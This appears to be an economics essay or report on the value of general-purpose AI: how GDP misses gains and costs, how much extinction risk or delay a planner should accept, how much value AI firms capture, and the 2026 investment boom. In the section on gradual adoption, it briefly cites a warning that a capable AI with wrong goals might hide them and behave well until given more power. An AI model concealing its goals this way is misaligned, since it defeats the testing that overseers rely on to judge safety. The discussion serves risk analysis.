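
The banker Nathan Rothschild was one of the richest people in the world when he died of an infection in 1836. He couldn't buy an antibiotic because nobody had discovered one. This example, from *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), weakens the argument that a high η puts a ceiling on the benefits of growth. That argument assumes people buy more and more of the same things. If growth also brings new things to buy, extra income may keep its value for longer.

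Trammell and Jones estimate the value of such changes from the risks people accept. If a worker takes an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 more pay, the worker values a life at about $10 million. That amount has risen over the decades for two reasons: life has become better, and richer people value each dollar less. The Ramsey rule separates the two by linking interest rates to how fast the value of a dollar falls. By this method, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime wellbeing in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual calculation from consumption gives about a doubling. But if the right interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one they use, the method implies that wellbeing has fallen by more than half, which is hard to believe. The estimate supports the claim that GDP can miss a lot, but it is too sensitive to the interest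 rate to show how much.

Longer life may be the largest benefit not counted in the $674 trillion. Charles Jones argues in Gilson (2024), *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that AI might cure cancer and heart disease. In his models, people who value extra consumption very little still value extra years of life highly, because the years give them time to enjoy what they already have. Anyone who believes η is 2 or more therefore has a stronger reason to want general-purpose AI for better medicine than for higher income.

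### Costs that GDP leaves out

GDP would miss some of the losses as well as the gains. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that paid work gives people a daily routine, company, status and skills as well as money. A teacher who retires and a teacher who loses her job to a machine may have the same income and the same free time, but the second has lost something she wanted to keep. GDP doesn't record her loss or, because it ignores leisure, the first teacher's gain. Americans produce more per person than the French partly because they work longer hours, and GDP doesn't account for the leisure they give up, according to an American Economic Association summary of research by Jones and Peter Klenow. If general-purpose AI let people work half as much for the same income, GDP would not rise.

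Pollution can raise GDP, because spending on clean-up counts as output. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a standard model of the economy and the climate to estimate the damage from the extra warming AI causes. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers did, the damage is equivalent to permanently losing 2.7 percent of consumption. If AI starts a new industrial revolution, the loss is 25.7 percent. Under current climate policy, the damage cancels between a fifth and a quarter of AI's economic gains. With strong emission cuts, and with AI helping people adapt, the losses shrink to 0.3 and 2.2 percent, so most of the damage depends on what governments do about emissions.

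### Land and attention

Some goods stay scarce however much machines produce. Russell counts land, raw materials and human attention among them. His target is a living standard that 12 percent of Americans now exceed, and part of the benefit of that income today is being able to outbid other people for a house near a good school or the sea. If everyone had $100,000, the same number of houses by the sea would sell for higher prices.

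The size of this effect depends on how much people spend on land and other goods in fixed supply. Suppose these goods take a fifth of spending, that share stays the same, and the supply of everything else rises tenfold. By a standard formula, living standards then rise about 6.3 times, and with logarithmic utility the gain in wellbeing is a fifth smaller than if everything had risen tenfold. If people find it hard to replace space and location with other goods, the share they spend on them will grow and the gain will be even smaller.

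Scarce goods also affect who receives the income. Korinek and Stiglitz consider an economy in which machines can fully replace workers but still need natural resources. Wages can't rise above what the machines cost, so in the long run all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of the resources. That could help poor countries with good farmland or the minerals that chips and batteries need. Oil exporters could lose if AI helps the rest of the world use less oil. Within each country, landowners would gain relative to renters.

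Everyone has some attention to sell. Nurses, teachers and friends can give only so many hours to other people, and AI can't add to those hours. If people still want that time as they get richer, its price should rise, and selling it would be one of the few ways left for a person with no shares or land to earn a good income.

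## How much risk is the prize worth, and what would a delay cost?

Russell estimates that general-purpose AI would be worth $13.5 quadrillion if it works. If it might go badly wrong, companies and countries have to decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait for a safer version, and they make that decision under pressure from their rivals. A useful benchmark is what a single planner with no rivals would choose on behalf of everyone.

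### The price of a year

If general-purpose AI arrives a year later than it could have and nothing else changes, every payment in Russell's stream also comes a year later. At a 5 percent discount rate, this lowers the stream's present value from $13.5 quadrillion to $12.8 quadrillion. The delay costs about $640 trillion, or five years of current world output, but that is only 4.8 percent of the total because the world still gets the income.

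A delay can be worthwhile if it makes success more likely. At a 5 percent discount rate, a year's delay breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 5 percent of its starting value. If the chance of losing everything is 20 percent, the delay has to cut it to 16 percent, which raises the chance of success from 80 percent to 84 percent.

Longer delays have to remove more risk. The table also shows the 2 percent rate that reflects impatience alone.

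| Delay | Value lost at 5% | Risk must fall from 20% to | Value lost at 2% | Risk must fall from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 16% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| 5 years | 21.6% | No fall is enough | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| 10 years | 38.6% | No fall is enough | 18.0% | 2.5% |

At 5 percent, a five-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. By the same arithmetic, a planner who thought the risk was below 4.8 percent would not wait even one year.

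In these figures, failure means losing only the prize. Human extinction would also destroy what the world already has, but that adds little to the loss in dollars. The $76 trillion a year that Russell starts from has a present value of about $1.5 quadrillion, and including it raises the required risk from 16 percent to 16.5. This odd result comes from valuing people's lives at their income. A planner who did that and counted every dollar equally would accept an almost 90 percent risk of extinction for an immediate tenfold rise in output, because an 11 percent chance of $750 trillion a year has a higher expected value than a certain $76 trillion.

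### Income against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) drops both assumptions. Judging by the risks people accept for money, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent each year it runs, but each of those years also carries a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. Another year therefore adds 10 percent to consumption, while a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner lets the AI run.

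As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. With logarithmic utility (an η of 1), that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33 percent. If η is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and the planner never starts.

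Jones says that these yearly risks are made up. To avoid them, he uses a second model to calculate the largest one-time risk of extinction the planner would accept if success permanently raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The table also shows the largest acceptable risk for AI that halves the death rate, and for AI that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the death rate |
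|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite income is worth so little in the lower rows because a high η caps the gains from money. Suppose death scores 0 and the average American's life today scores 6. If η is 2, no income can raise the score above 7, so even infinite income would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to 7 anyway, which in Jones's model halves the benefit and lowers the maximum justified risk to 7.1 percent.

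Longer life has no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and a 1 percent yearly chance of dying has the same effect, so each year is worth about 2 percent less than the one before. Halving the death rate cuts this to 1.5 percent and makes the rest of a person's life worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25 percent risk, most of the 26.5 to 30 percent in the lower rows.

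Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's odds are the same. Many people think extinction is far worse because nobody would come afterwards. If AI doesn't lengthen life, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI does lengthen life, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. That figure depends on population growth staying permanently higher. In a variant where the number of births is fixed and lives become twice as long, the limit is 50 percent.

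### Paying for safety

In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. That is too high for a planner who expects only more income and whose η is 2 or more, but acceptable to one who expects lives to become twice as long. Jones (2025) cites the survey in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, but takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

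During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years, which cuts it from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP.

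Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. For the United States, 8.1 percent is about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly three times what Furman estimates Americans spend on data centres. The least certain input is how much spending reduces the risk, which Jones assumes and does not measure.

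If the whole world spent the same share, the cost would be about $10 trillion a year. By Russell's figures, a year's delay would cost $640 trillion, or about $170 trillion after adjusting for extra income being worth less to richer people. So if spending can make AI safer, a planner should spend heavily on that before choosing to wait. Waiting makes more sense for work that more money can't speed up, such as watching how a system behaves over months of use.

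### Counting years of life

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) measures the gain from superintelligence in years of life. The paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The paper's tolerance for risk surprised many readers because Bostrom is a philosopher who helped make the danger of advanced AI a subject of serious study.

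The simplest version compares building it now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people of every age might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Building it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

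The 97 percent limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, and the limit falls to 44 percent. Discounting also explains much of the gap between Bostrom and Jones. At Jones's 1 percent rate, even an endless life is worth only twice as much as the life people can expect now, so longer life alone could never justify a risk above 50 percent.

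Bostrom then lets the planner wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting a year cuts the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, from 20 to 18. But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch would have prevented that death in 80 percent of cases, so waiting also adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of an avoidable death. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best launch date is only eight months away.

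The next table comes from a fuller version, which discounts future years by 3 percent, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and values extra years somewhat less as life gets longer.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
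| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Even when the best wait in the model is long, the risk at launch is still high. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the planner waits more than eight years and then launches with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's best-known advice is to get to a capable system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It comes from a version of his model in which the speed of safety progress changes. Before a capable system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research, so progress speeds up for about a year and then slows. The recommended pause usually lasts between a few months and a little over a year.

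The length of that pause depends mostly on the model's assumptions. Fast progress is assumed to end after 3.6 months and good progress after 1.3 years, and most of the recommended pauses end at exactly one of those two points. The argument for pausing late is more general, because it assumes only that researchers learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. Tests can help too. In one scenario, a planner who launches only when the test results are good enough waits almost two years longer on average and cuts the risk at launch from 20 percent to 17 percent.

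Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or into military programmes.

### Who the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and a 2003 paper showed that their interests could justify very long delays if waiting made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drops those people and postpones the analysis that would include them. Bostrom replies in the paper's online discussion that the person-affecting view, which leaves them out, is one part of a more complicated ethics and that it is useful to examine the parts one at a time. He does not claim that it is the correct view overall.

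The argument for launching within months holds only for people who would give up almost nothing for those who come later. One commenter reran the case in which the best wait was eight months, but assumed that people would give up a tenth of their expected years to protect future generations. The best wait became 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen from 20 percent to about 6 percent. People would still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

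How many people are like that is disputed. Another commenter argued that falling birth rates and the way people vote and save show little concern for the distant future. A critic replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily. People can also care about the future for the sake of their own grandchildren. Bostrom answers that concern for the young favours waiting and concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel, but this covers only relatives who are already alive.

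The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom replies that an analysis of people's interests can inform the decision whoever makes it, and that the decision will probably not come from an ideal process anyway.

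No launch date would suit everyone. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier one, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. In Jones's first model, if η is 2, an American who consumes half the average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while one who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. The outcome of a world vote would therefore depend heavily on how voters expected the gains to be shared.

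In Bostrom's main calculations, everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten received the treatment, the other nine would take the same risk without benefiting. Average life expectancy would then be 176 years instead of 1,400, and the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest version would fall from 97 to 77 percent.

### Other ways to live longer

The argument for hurrying weakens if people could live much longer without superintelligence. Commenters suggested ageing research and cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agrees that either would make a longer wait reasonable, but notes that very few people have ever signed up for cryonics and that progress against ageing has been slow.

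Bostrom modeled a case in which the death rate falls to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a capable system already available, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the discount rate is also cut from 3 to 1.5 percent, it grows to almost 15 years. One critic complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical advance is, although the paper works through many speeds of safety progress. The omission matters because AI that is already useful in biology, but not capable of everything, might deliver part of the medical gain while the riskier system is held back. Bostrom accepts this possibility and treats it as another reason to pause late.

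### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Jones and Bostrom both reduce the choice to when to start or stop. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to spread a new technology through the economy while people are still learning how dangerous it is. Jones sums up their result as a case for delaying adoption when the damage would be irreversible.

Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe and adding $10 billion a year forever, and a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage a year. If the damage is permanent, adopting the technology now has an expected value of $4 billion a year, worth $80 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. If a year of testing would show whether it is safe, waiting for the result and adopting only a safe technology is worth $171 billion. But if people could undo the damage after a year, adopting now would be worth $175 billion, slightly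 more than waiting. In this example, caution is valuable almost entirely because the damage is irreversible.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up as people learn more. If a disaster would do more damage when the technology is more productive, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A larger prize would then be a reason for more caution, the opposite of what Russell's magnet suggests. A planner who bears the whole loss would choose this path, but firms that bear only part of the loss adopt the technology too fast.

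A planner could start with uses where a failure would be small or easy to reverse, such as drafting letters, and leave power grids until later. That works only if the danger shows up in the early uses. Haggstrom warns that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might hide them. If it did, years of good behaviour in low-risk work would be little evidence of what it would do with more power.

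## How much of the value can one company keep?

A company weighs only the part of the gain from general-purpose AI that it expects to keep, while a planner acting for everyone would weigh the whole gain. In the earlier example, an AI company that did a $500 tax job for $20 kept about 1 percent of the gain. Those prices were made up, but there is an estimate of the real share for past inventions.

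### Nordhaus's two percent

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices. The 2.2 percent counts only what firms earned from an innovation beyond the ordinary return on their investment.

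Company accounts don't list profits from innovation separately, so Nordhaus inferred them from how productivity, prices and profits moved together. If a new machine cuts a factory's costs and the owner keeps the gain, the price stays the same and the profit margin widens. If competitors copy the machine, the price falls and the margin shrinks again. In American business outside farming, prices mostly fell along with costs. Nordhaus concluded that innovators keep about 7 percent of the benefit at first, and that their share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year.

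Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while the saving continues. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the innovator's income is worth 2.2 percent of the total saving. At 5 percent, the share falls to 1.4 percent, because the later years, when customers keep almost everything, count for more.

The two percent estimate is an average across the whole economy over half a century, and a firm with a patented drug may keep far more for years. Some productivity growth comes from public research that no firm could have charged for, so firms probably keep a larger share of the value of their own inventions. The data also end before Google and Facebook grew large. Two percent is a reasonable starting point for AI, but a company with an unusually strong position could keep several times that share.

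NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that part of the dot-com bubble arose because investors overestimated how much of the value innovators could keep. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, draws the same lesson for AI. He told Pringle (2026), in *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*, that investors 25 years ago were right about the internet's economic potential, but many of them still lost a lot of money.

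### Two percent of what?

The table applies 2 percent to three estimates from earlier sections. The last two rows assume that the gain starts now and never grows.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra output per year | Present value at 5% | 2% of the present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, phased in over 20 years | $674 trillion in the end | $6.8 quadrillion | $136 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, 7% more world output | $9 trillion | $179 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
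| Acemoglu, 1% more American output | $0.33 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $0.13 trillion |

The 2 percent is divided among all the companies that profit from AI, including chip designers and cloud providers. If Russell is right, this is no obstacle, because the total would be $136 trillion, more than a year of world output. Even a 2 percent chance of that outcome would be worth $2.7 trillion, so an investor can bet on it while thinking it very unlikely. If Acemoglu is right, the total would be about $130 billion, roughly what the largest cloud companies now spend on buildings and equipment in two months.

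### What investors were betting in late 2026

Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash these companies earn from their operations. They make up the difference with leases, joint ventures and borrowing.

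Goldman Sachs reached a similar total from forecasts of chip sales, which imply $765 billion of AI investment in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh's latest estimate of AI investment in the United States is about $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.2 percent of GDP a year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Railway investment was about 2.2 percent of GDP a year in the late nineteenth century, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

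Anthropic's share listing on 19 November gave the clearest view of what investors think a single AI company is worth. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares. At the end of the first day its market value was about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In early October some prospective buyers thought $2 trillion was fair. A month later, after technology shares fell, some were considering $1.1 trillion, although nothing learned in that month would have halved the value of general-purpose AI to the world.

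Anthropic's revenue rose from nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (NDTV, *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Shows Sweeping AI Vision, Surging Costs*) to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026). Its annualised revenue, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $81 billion by the end of October (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI, which was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year.

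Xinhua reports a net loss of $104 billion for Anthropic's first nine months of 2026, but most of that comes from how the company accounts for financing that investors can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of this financing, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million but a net loss of $66.3 billion. In the third it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, so its operations were close to breaking even.

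Anthropic's planned spending is a better sign of how much growth it expects. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion through 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is nearly as much as October's annualised revenue, and $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030.

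Some of this money may never be spent. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in a filing a week earlier depended on conditions such as financing and permits or came with a right to cancel. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer, and Anthropic has to pay the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computers.

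PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and would have to keep 40 to 50 percent of it after the direct costs of serving customers. That revenue would be four to six times October's rate. Anthropic's valuation in November was higher than $965 billion.

### Paying for the data centres

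Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI capacity built by 2032, once it is all running, would need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year to earn its owners a 10 percent return (EconoTimes, *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, 2026). He doesn't predict that the industry will earn that much. He made this estimate in October, replacing his September estimate of about $3.7 trillion.

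A rough calculation shows why the requirement is so high. About two thirds of the $9 trillion goes to computing equipment, which he assumes lasts six years. Recovering $6 trillion in six years with a 10 percent return takes about $1.4 trillion a year. Buildings and power supplies last much longer and add about $0.3 trillion a year. If half of revenue is left as cash after running costs, the combined $1.7 trillion requires $3.4 trillion of annual revenue, close to the published figure.

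The requirement depends heavily on the assumptions about equipment and margins. If the equipment lasts only three years, the requirement rises to $5.7 trillion. If only a third of revenue is left as cash, it rises to $5.38 trillion.

In September Van Nieuwerburgh found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, then about $100 billion, would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year to meet the requirement. Starting from October's $131 billion, it would have to grow by a little over 70 percent a year until the end of 2032. These rates somewhat overstate the growth the two companies need, because Google, Meta and Microsoft will use much of the new capacity for their own search, advertising and cloud businesses.

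The consultancy Bain expects the world to spend $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031. It assumes that companies can sustain this if it takes about a quarter of their sales, as it has for cloud providers. They would then need $6 trillion in annual revenue, as TechRadar's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* explains. If they could sustain spending 40 percent of sales, $3.75 trillion would be enough.

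Bain thinks existing kinds of AI service could bring in up to $1.8 trillion, which leaves $4.2 trillion to come from products that mostly don't exist yet, such as advanced robots, according to Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*. A year earlier, Bain had estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Quartz's *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says*. Although AI revenue has soared since then, the gap has grown fivefold because planned spending has grown so much.

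Customers won't pay $3.55 trillion a year unless AI is worth at least that much to them. That is about 11 percent of current American GDP, and AI adds that much only in the higher ten-year forecasts. Foreign customers would pay part of it, and part would be money people already spend, such as advertising budgets that move from one website to another. Even so, investors are betting on far larger effects than Acemoglu estimates. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, JPMorgan calculated that American productivity would have to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year for a decade to justify the share price of the chip designer Nvidia alone. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent in the past year.

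Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs argued in October 2025 that the spending was not too big. They estimated that AI would bring owners of capital in the United States income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, AI investment was less than 1 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh now expects $9 trillion of spending by 2032, which is close to Goldman's central estimate, so the margin for error is much smaller. Briggs and colleagues also said that the eventual winners were "less clear", which matters more to someone who owns shares in one company than to the economy as a whole.

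An industry can benefit the public even when its investors lose money. Asharq Al-Awsat points out that trains kept running after the crash of 1873 bankrupted railway companies. If AI companies fail, new owners could buy their data centres cheaply and charge less for computing, which would pass more of the value on to customers. But the chips would be worth little after a few years, whereas the railways left track that lasted for decades.

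### How a company could keep more

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company with more customers can spread the cost further. Size also helps a company book scarce computers before its rivals do. Anthropic told investors that computing power would be the main limit on the supply of advanced AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic ran short in the third quarter and had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A company with capacity to spare can charge high prices during a shortage, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns against using today's prices to predict prices after the data centres under construction open.

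Customers' data could also strengthen a leading company. When people correct an AI assistant's work, they show its maker what went wrong, and the company with the most users sees the most mistakes. Search engines improved in a similar way by recording which results people clicked. The advantage is weaker in business AI, because companies often forbid suppliers from training models on their confidential documents.

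AI that improves AI may be the strongest advantage. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which raises the possibility that a leader could pull away. Suppose one company is six months ahead, and the pace of progress doubles for any company whose models reach a certain level. The leader speeds up first, and its rival speeds up six months later. The rival is still six months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the gap in ability doubles. The leader would escape its rival completely only if progress kept speeding up with each generation and the rival could not copy the methods.

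The fourth advantage is lock-in, the difficulty of switching to a rival. A company that has built its accounting around one AI system, with years of stored instructions and records, might stay even if another system became slightly better. So far the lock-in looks weak. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the company warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could leave, according to NDTV. Khaleej Times reports that Meta, one of those large customers, has been trying to use Anthropic's models less as it builds its own. But 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025, so the company depends less on any one of them.

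### How the value reaches customers

Epoch AI, the research group behind the GATE model, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times cheaper.

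A company that sold AI at only one level of ability would have to multiply its sales volume by 13 every year to keep its revenue steady. Demand has grown fast enough to raise the leading companies' revenue, partly because customers move on to newer models and more demanding work. But a company can charge high prices only for what its competitors can't yet do, and they keep catching up.

Import AI, a newsletter, describes research that measures how this affects economic statistics. Adjusted for quality, American AI output grew about 24-fold in 2024 and again in 2025, while ordinary statistics showed slow growth in dollar terms. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate how useful a model is at work. If it is even roughly right, customers get much more for each dollar every year, the pattern Nordhaus found in the rest of the economy.

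Close rivals also push prices down. OpenAI has cut prices on its cheaper models, said that this increased use, and told investors that more cuts were possible. No single model dominates. Khaleej Times cites figures from the expense platform Ramp showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13 percent of businesses' AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable about 8 percent.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge even if they stop undercutting each other. A customer can run such a model on rented computers for little more than the cost of the computing, so a leading company can charge extra only for the difference in quality. In a study by the consultancy Capgemini, 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year because their AI bills had exceeded their budgets.

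Suppliers take their share before an AI company earns any profit. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than one and a half times its revenue. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell it computing power, own shares in it, resell its models and build competing ones. They can profit from Anthropic's growth as suppliers and shareholders even when their own models lose customers to it.

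### When being first matters

Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who estimated the effect of data centres on GDP, thinks having the best model matters a great deal for only a few purposes. He told Sweet in *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), a September interview for the Harvard Gazette, that the race has no finish line. He compared frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 miles an hour to 500, which matters to racing drivers, though a car that does 100 is fast enough for everyone else.

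In Furman's view, only people in cybersecurity, espionage and some cutting-edge research need the best model, because in those fields the second-best may not work at all. Everyone else can increasingly manage with a much weaker model, so the leading companies may be competing for a shrinking part of the market.

The car comparison fits AI that answers questions better than it fits general-purpose AI. A household that needs a letter drafted gains nothing from a model that can also design a drug, but a construction firm would gain a great deal from the first system that could run a whole building site, and at first only one company might sell it. Furman's argument would still apply once rivals caught up, so the value of being first depends on how long that takes. If it takes them a few months, the leader has little time to charge high prices.

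Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, by contrast expects "the vast amount of value" to go to whoever is at the frontier. He and Nordhaus could both be right, because the frontier companies could take most of the AI industry's profits even if those profits were a tiny part of the world's gain.

### Spending like a monopolist in a crowded market

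Furman observes that AI companies' spending and share prices are what he would expect if one of them were going to take most of the market, as Google did in search and Facebook in social networking. Those companies had network effects, meaning each new user made the service more valuable to the others. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it. But an AI assistant works just as well if everyone else uses a different one, and switching between them is still fairly easy.

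The spending could be reasonable even if each company knows it will probably lose. Suppose four companies have an equal chance of winning a market worth $10 trillion to the winner and nothing to the others. Each can justify spending up to $2.5 trillion, so together they could spend the entire $10 trillion. If all four instead end up as close competitors that earn $500 billion each, they can justify only $2 trillion in total. A company that sees even a modest chance of a single winner will spend much more than it could justify if it expected only close competition.

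Valuations don't show whether investors expect Anthropic or OpenAI to dominate the market or the two to share it. Anthropic is valued at $1.3 trillion and OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nearly equal values would make sense if each had the same chance of dominating, but also if they were going to share the market. Investors can also buy shares in both companies without deciding which outcome is more likely.

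Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, so it also has reason to spend on AI to avoid losing customers. That spending protects existing profits, so a forecast of new AI revenue can't show whether it is worthwhile.

The people in charge can also become rich before anyone knows whether the investment has paid off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. Furman notes that a company's position at the frontier affects its market value, and therefore how many of its part-owners receive millions or billions of dollars. If the company later turns out to capture 2 percent or less of the value it creates, much of the loss will fall on whoever holds the shares then.

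## What do models of races say about the size of the prize?

Firms also race for patents, contracts and market share, and economists have built models of such races since at least the 1970s. A bigger prize usually makes the rivals in these models spend more. Its effect on how much risk they accept is weaker and depends on what each would lose in a disaster.

### How much rivals spend

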